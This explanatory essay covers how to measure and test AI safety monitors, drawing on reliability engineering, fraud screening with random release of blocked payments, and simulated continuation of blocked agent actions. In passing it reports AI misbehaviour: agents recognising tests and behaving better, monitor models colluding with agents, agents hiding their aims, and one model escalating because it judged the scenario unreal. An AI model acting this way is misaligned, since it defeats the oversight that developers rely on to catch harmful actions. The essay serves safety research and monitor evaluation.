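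AI developers also rely on layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that several techniques for keeping AI safe would protect no better than one if they all failed under the same conditions, and it compares seven techniques across seven such conditions. Anthropic had a shared failure of this kind when a single setting turned off both its filters for contractors and their logging. Like Hauge and colleagues, a developer could estimate β by counting how many of its recorded faults in barriers and monitors affected both. It would probably have too few faults for a precise estimate, but a rough one would be better than assuming β is zero.

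### Why testing alone can't show a very low failure rate

The failure rate λ describes parts that break at random. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails because of design mistakes that are there from the beginning, and it may run for years before an input exposes one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much anyone could learn about such mistakes from testing. Their best-known example was a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it. They calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as:

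t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running as long again without a failure. To get a 50% chance of a billion more hours, testers would first need to run it for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Other evidence provides limited assurance. If a company's methods have worked on all of its last ten products, and nothing else is known about the methods, the expected chance that they will work on the next one is 11 in 12, assuming the new product resembles the old ones. Finding and fixing mistakes also gets slower over time, because the mistakes that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military system, testers had to run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure at an early stage, and for 70 times at a later one. Each fix might also introduce a new mistake. Two versions of a program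 written by separate teams fail together less often than a single version fails, but more often than they would if their failures were independent, because an input that one version fails on is probably hard for both.

Some readers took the paper to mean that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed limit. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but they wrote that confidence would then depend more on whether the test setup could be trusted. They had already discussed another option in 1993, which is to design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be so reliable.

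Most claims about AI monitors are far from these limits, because a developer can construct the 59 cases needed to show 95% recall on a given kind of attack. The limits matter if a developer wants to claim that its monitor would miss fewer than one in a million catastrophic acts.

### What carries over to AI monitors

A developer can adopt the scheduled test almost unchanged. Staff would regularly send a harmless constructed attack through the real system, from an ordinary account, and check that the barrier blocks it, the log records it, the monitor flags it and somebody responds. Some tests have to use an action that the barrier lets through, in order to test the monitor. The attack should be one that a working monitor always catches, so that a miss means something is broken.

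The plant formula works reasonably well for faults of this kind. Suppose a configuration error turns off a monitor once every two years on average. With yearly tests, the monitor is off and undetected about 21% of the time (using the exact average, because λT/2 is too rough for such a long interval). With weekly tests, the figure is about 0.5%. A weekly test would have exposed Anthropic's faulty contractor setting within days, provided somebody looked at the result.

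Tests also have to cover the routes by which work reaches the monitor. If a gap affects a tenth of traffic, as one did at OpenAI for part of 2026, a test sent by a random route has a 10% chance of hitting it. It takes 29 such tests, or about a month of daily testing, to have a 95% chance of finding the gap. Staff must also undo any changes they make for a test. If they exempt a test account from blocking and forget to remove the exemption, they make the same mistake as the people who left the lever down.

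The practice of recording every demand also applies to AI monitors, where a demand is any real attempt that gets past the barrier. Each time staff discover one, they could record whether the monitor flagged it, how long the response took and what else was out of order at the time. They should do this even when no harm resulted, because the gauge had failed 14 times without causing damage before the fire.

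The constant failure rate does not carry over. Rising gasoline lifts a float in much the same way every time, whereas misbehavior varies, and one of Anthropic's monitors caught anything from all to almost none of the attacks in a set, depending on who had made them. A monitor that misses a certain kind of attack hasn't broken since the last test. It has a design fault, which no schedule of tests will repair. If m is the miss rate of a monitor that is working as designed, its overall chance of failure is roughly:

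λT / 2 + m

With an m of 10% and the configuration error above, weekly tests give about 10.5% and daily tests about 10.1%. To reduce m, the developer has to find out what the monitor misses and change the monitor to catch it. λ and m can shift suddenly when the developer releases a new agent or revises the monitor, so it should repeat the tests after every such change as well as on a regular schedule.

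Unlike gasoline, an AI agent may respond to being tested. METR has raised the possibility that a model recognizes a test and behaves better than usual. One remedy is the kind of control evaluation described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which a human red team controls the untrusted model and tries to get harmful actions past the safeguards. The result then doesn't depend on whether the model chooses to misbehave. The paper warns that such an evaluation can still mislead if the monitor is an AI model that would collude with the agent in real use.

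Such evaluations usually form part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI companies now include them in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most safety cases proposed for AI justify a release on the grounds that the developer found no problems at that point. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. They want a safety case to cover a system from design to retirement, with a log of known hazards and what the developer has done about each. If Buncefield's managers had kept such a log up to date, they would have seen both the sticking gauge and the unreliable switch.

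Feakins and colleagues also expect many of the quantitative methods used in other industries to work poorly for advanced AI, because it is so uncertain and its behavior isn't deterministic. This seems right for m, but too pessimistic for faults that switch a monitor off, which a developer can count and test for much as a plant does. But the developer has no target to meet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that car and aircraft makers have standards that set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so each developer decides for itself how often to test its monitors and how many misses to accept.

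## Random release of blocked payments in fraud screening

A payment company's fraud filter makes decisions all day, whereas a plant's shutdown system may wait years for an emergency. The company still has trouble judging those decisions, because a blocked payment never goes through and nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. Stripe, an online payment company, dealt with this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. It could afford to do so because a fraudulent payment costs a limited amount of money. The harm from an AI agent's actions isn't always limited in this way.

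### Why a retrained model got worse

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat recorded in 2018, describes how Stripe trained a model to predict which payments cardholders would later dispute as fraud. Stripe blocked payments that scored above 50. A year later, it trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and the new model did much worse, both in validation and in use. Manapat says changes in fraudsters' methods didn't explain such a large drop. The old model's blocks had kept much of the fraud it recognized out of the new training data.

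Suppose 1,000 payments come through a service that hides the buyer's location, and 600 of them are fraudulent. The old model blocks 900, including 590 of the fraudulent ones. Only 10 of the 100 completed payments are fraudulent, so a new model trained on completed payments estimates the risk of fraud at 10%, when it is actually 60%. If the new model replaces the old one, it may let most of these fraudulent payments through.

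Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this kind of problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is bail. If the judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have failed to return. Medical statisticians had long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that would confirm a diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper.

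D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on a model for approving small loans. The model was easy to check where it was stricter than the human loan officers, because the records showed whether the borrowers it would have refused had repaid. But where the model would have approved an applicant the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

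Lakkaraju and colleagues partly address the problem of missing outcomes by using differences between judges, since lenient judges release more defendants, whose outcomes can then be observed. A payment company with a single filter has no more lenient filter to use for this comparison.

### Medical warnings that appear to fail

In hospitals, the outcome is visible, but treatment may have changed it. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment. A warning model raises 160 alerts, 80 of them for these patients, and treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 80. Only 40 patients then deteriorate, 20 of them after an alert. Based on the hospital's records, the model's recall appears to be 50% and its precision 12.5%, but the true figures are 80% and 50%.

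Lenert and colleagues warned of this effect in 2019. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated it with a model whose true performance never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, observed recall was off by about 40% and observed precision by about 65%. Retraining can then make the model worse. In a simulation reported by HealthDay, a medical news service, a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged) after one retraining.

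A model can also look better than it is. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies, the prediction looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that cause harm when used, even though their measured performance stays good.

A hospital could withhold a model's alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its performance on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger those patients once the alerts are part of standard care. They prefer to estimate the effect of treatment statistically, but this assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who recovers, and nobody can test that assumption.

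### Letting a random share through

Stripe's first solution was to release a random 5% of the payments that scored above 50. Suppose a filter picks out 2,000 payments to block and the company releases 100 of them. Cardholders later dispute 60 of the 100 as fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the filter picked out, so about 1,200 of the 2,000 were fraudulent, and the filter's precision is about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points.

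To calculate recall, the company also needs the number of frauds that scored too low to be blocked. It can count these from disputes because the payments went through. If there were 300, the filter flagged 1,200 of 1,500 frauds, a recall of about 80%. Allowing for the uncertainty in precision, recall is between about 77% and 82%. Without any releases, the company would not know how many of the 2,000 payments were fraudulent, so it would know only that recall was between 0% and 87%.

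In return, the company lets through 60 frauds it would otherwise have stopped, though it also accepts 40 good payments it would have refused. The results come late because cardholders may take weeks or months to notice a fraud. Stripe waited about 60 days for disputes before training a model on a payment.

The general formula weights each released fraud by the inverse of its release probability:

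estimated frauds among would-be blocks = sum of (1 / release probability) over the released frauds

A fraudulent payment with release probability p enters the count with that probability and has a weight of 1/p, so on average it counts once. This works only if every payment has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition usually fails with selective labels, because the clearest cases for refusal never go through.

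The same weights also correct the training data. In the example of the hidden locations, releasing 5% of the 900 blocked payments would let through 45, about 30 of them fraudulent. If each released payment counts 20 times, the apparent risk returns to about 60%. Stripe could also test any number of new models on the same released payments.

The method assumes that released payments are independent, but a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking each checkout session as a whole.

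### Releasing fewer of the likeliest frauds

Stripe then varied the release rate, letting through more payments just above the threshold and very few with scores near 100. The model's predictions are least certain near the threshold, so the company learns more from each release there and allows less fraud. Manapat compares this to spending a budget for fraud the company deliberately allows, say $10,000 a month, where it will learn the most.

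Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 payments score just above the threshold, and 30% of them are fraudulent. The other 1,000 have high scores, and 90% are fraudulent. The company releases 100 payments in total and estimates the fraud rate in each group separately.

| Release rate near the threshold | Release rate at high scores | Frauds allowed | Margin of error on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 60 | about 7.6 points |
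| 6% | 4% | 54 | about 7.4 points |
| 9% | 1% | 36 | about 10.4 points |

Shifting releases slightly from high-scoring payments toward those near the threshold lowers the cost and improves the estimate. A large shift saves more money, but the estimate for high scores depends on ten payments that count 100 times each. At release rates of 9.9% near the threshold and 0.1% for high scores, the company would release about one high-scoring payment and estimate that the whole group contained either 1,000 frauds or none. Stripe had this problem when it tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days. The estimates jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the period.

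*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) considers the opposite policy, which gives the highest release rate to the cases most likely to be refused, because they are otherwise the least likely to enter the data. In lending, this would mean approving people who are likely to default, and those borrowers would suffer much of the harm from the lender's learning.

*Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, explains that regulation or the product's design often prevents companies from releasing any blocked payments. Tocker instead matches blocked payments with completed ones that a model rates as similarly risky, and uses the known outcomes of the completed payments to estimate those of the blocked ones. On a public set of card payments with simulated blocking, the best version's estimates were off by about 3 percentage points on average. In simulations where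 the model had the wrong form, however, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only about three quarters of the time.

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that uses a similar substitute and was tested on payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The system rates risk from 1 to 5 and blocks payments rated 4 or above. It uses the outcomes of completed payments rated 3 to decide whether to release some of those rated 4. Both methods depend on blocked payments resembling completed ones, which a company can check directly only by releasing some of the blocked payments.

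### Which agent actions a company could release

An AI company could randomly release some of the actions that its live monitor would block, provided they would do little damage and could be undone. Suppose the monitor would block 2,000 attempts to overwrite files in a folder with automatic backups. Releasing 5% would let through 100 overwrites, of which 60 might be harmful. If an engineer needs ten minutes to restore the files after each harmful overwrite, the test would take ten hours of work.

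Now suppose that two of the 2,000 actions would each destroy a production database, at a cost of $5 million. With a 5% release rate, the company has about a 10% chance of losing at least one database, and its expected loss is $500,000. A rate of 0.1% cuts the expected loss to $10,000, but the company would then release only about two actions and learn almost nothing. The loss on a payment can't greatly exceed its amount, but the damage from an agent's action may have no obvious limit. The company also can't rely on the monitor to pick out the dangerous actions, because it is testing the monitor's judgment.

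The company could instead exclude whole categories from random release, such as actions that involve credentials, send data outside the company or change a shared system. But it would then never see what blocked actions in those categories would have done, and weighting the results from other categories could not fill that gap. The company would learn only how well the monitor handles minor mistakes, when the serious ones matter more.

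To learn from releasing an agent's blocked action, a company would also have to allow the actions that follow, for the same reason that Stripe releases whole sessions. If it allows one step and blocks the next, it doesn't learn what the agent would have gone on to do. But if it lets the run continue, a reversible first step may lead to an irreversible later one.

Releasing attempts that a sandbox would block has similar problems. In the earlier example of 594 blocked attempts a year, a 5% release rate would let about 30 continue, five times as many as got past the sandbox on their own. The offline monitor would have more complete records, but the added records would cover only the kinds of attempts that a sandbox recognizes. Some of the released attempts would also send private files to outside servers, which nobody can undo.

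Releasing blocked actions is in one respect less necessary for agents than for payments, because a reviewer can often judge a blocked command from the record or ask the user whether they authorized it. Release is most useful when the record is ambiguous, as with a refused connection that could have been data theft or a routine download.

Random release also does not reveal the cases that the monitor misses. Cardholders report missed frauds because they want their money back, but nobody may notice when an agent quietly copies a file. If the 300 missed frauds in the payment example had been 1,200, recall would have been 50% instead of 80%.

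A company can use weighted sampling to choose which runs to audit, which can help it find missed cases without letting anything harmful through. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Their simulations suggest that this can keep a model from learning the true pattern of fraud. When they chose claims at random in proportion to the predicted chance, the model appeared to learn the pattern correctly.

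Suppose a million unflagged agent runs contain 100 missed cases, 90 of them among the 10,000 runs with middling scores. Reviewers who read 2,000 runs chosen uniformly would have about an 18% chance of finding even one case. If they instead read 1,000 of the middling runs and 1,000 of the 990,000 low-scoring runs, they would find about nine, assuming they recognize every case they read. Their estimate of the total number of missed cases would still be unstable, because a single case found among the low-scoring runs would add 990 to it.

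### Continuing a blocked action in simulation

A company could also block the action and let a copy of the agent continue in a simulation. The copy would receive a fake result showing that the action had succeeded, and another AI model would generate simulated results for its later commands. The company could do this for every blocked action, so it would not need sampling or weights. Unlike the replicas of the 2026 incidents, each simulation would start from an agent's real work and its own decision to attempt the action.

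OpenAI has built much of what this would require, though for another purpose. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI previews a new model by having it continue conversations recorded with an older one. For coding agents, a second model simulates the tools. In an early version, a discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original run, the code repository, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to some outside resources. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the discriminator were guessing.

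OpenAI's method can't measure behavior that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Starting from blocked attempts would largely avoid this limit, because the agent has already attempted the rare behavior. But realism would be harder to achieve, because there is no original run to copy from after a blocked action, and nobody knows what the unlisted server would have replied.

Small departures from reality can cause large errors. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. For example, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4 using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Simulated results can also affect how accurately a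 judge assesses the record. In *Gecko* (2026), an AI judge of whether agents had completed their tasks had a true-positive rate of 96.7% with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones.

The agent might also notice the simulation. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated chat traffic as a test, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all of the traditional evaluations. That is encouraging, but OpenAI simulated only one reply per conversation. If each invented result had a 1% chance of revealing the simulation, an agent would notice in 63% of runs with 100 such results. An agent might also become suspicious if a forbidden action worked when it expected a refusal.

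OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment evaluation results. Suppose 100 blocked attempts would have ended in harm. In 30 of the simulations, the agent notices the test and stops. The monitor flags 63 of the other 70, so its recall appears to be 90%. But an agent careful enough to notice may also be better at hiding its aims. If the monitor would have flagged only 9 of those 30 in reality, its true recall is 72%. The company again has selective labels, because it sees how an attempt ends only when the agent doesn't notice. This time it can't correct for the selection, since it doesn't know each agent's chance of noticing. Another agent might react as Mythos 5 did and go further because it thinks nobody involved is real, which would make harmless attempts look dangerous.

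*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses an AI detector to rate whether each command's result is real or simulated. A company could use such a detector to discard unconvincing simulations, but an agent may notice signs that the detector misses.

A better check would be to release a random sample of blocked actions that are low-stakes and reversible, and also simulate those same actions. If the real and simulated runs often ended differently, the company would know not to rely on simulation for dangerous actions. If the results usually matched, it would have some reason to trust the simulations, but agents may look harder for signs of a test when attempting something serious.
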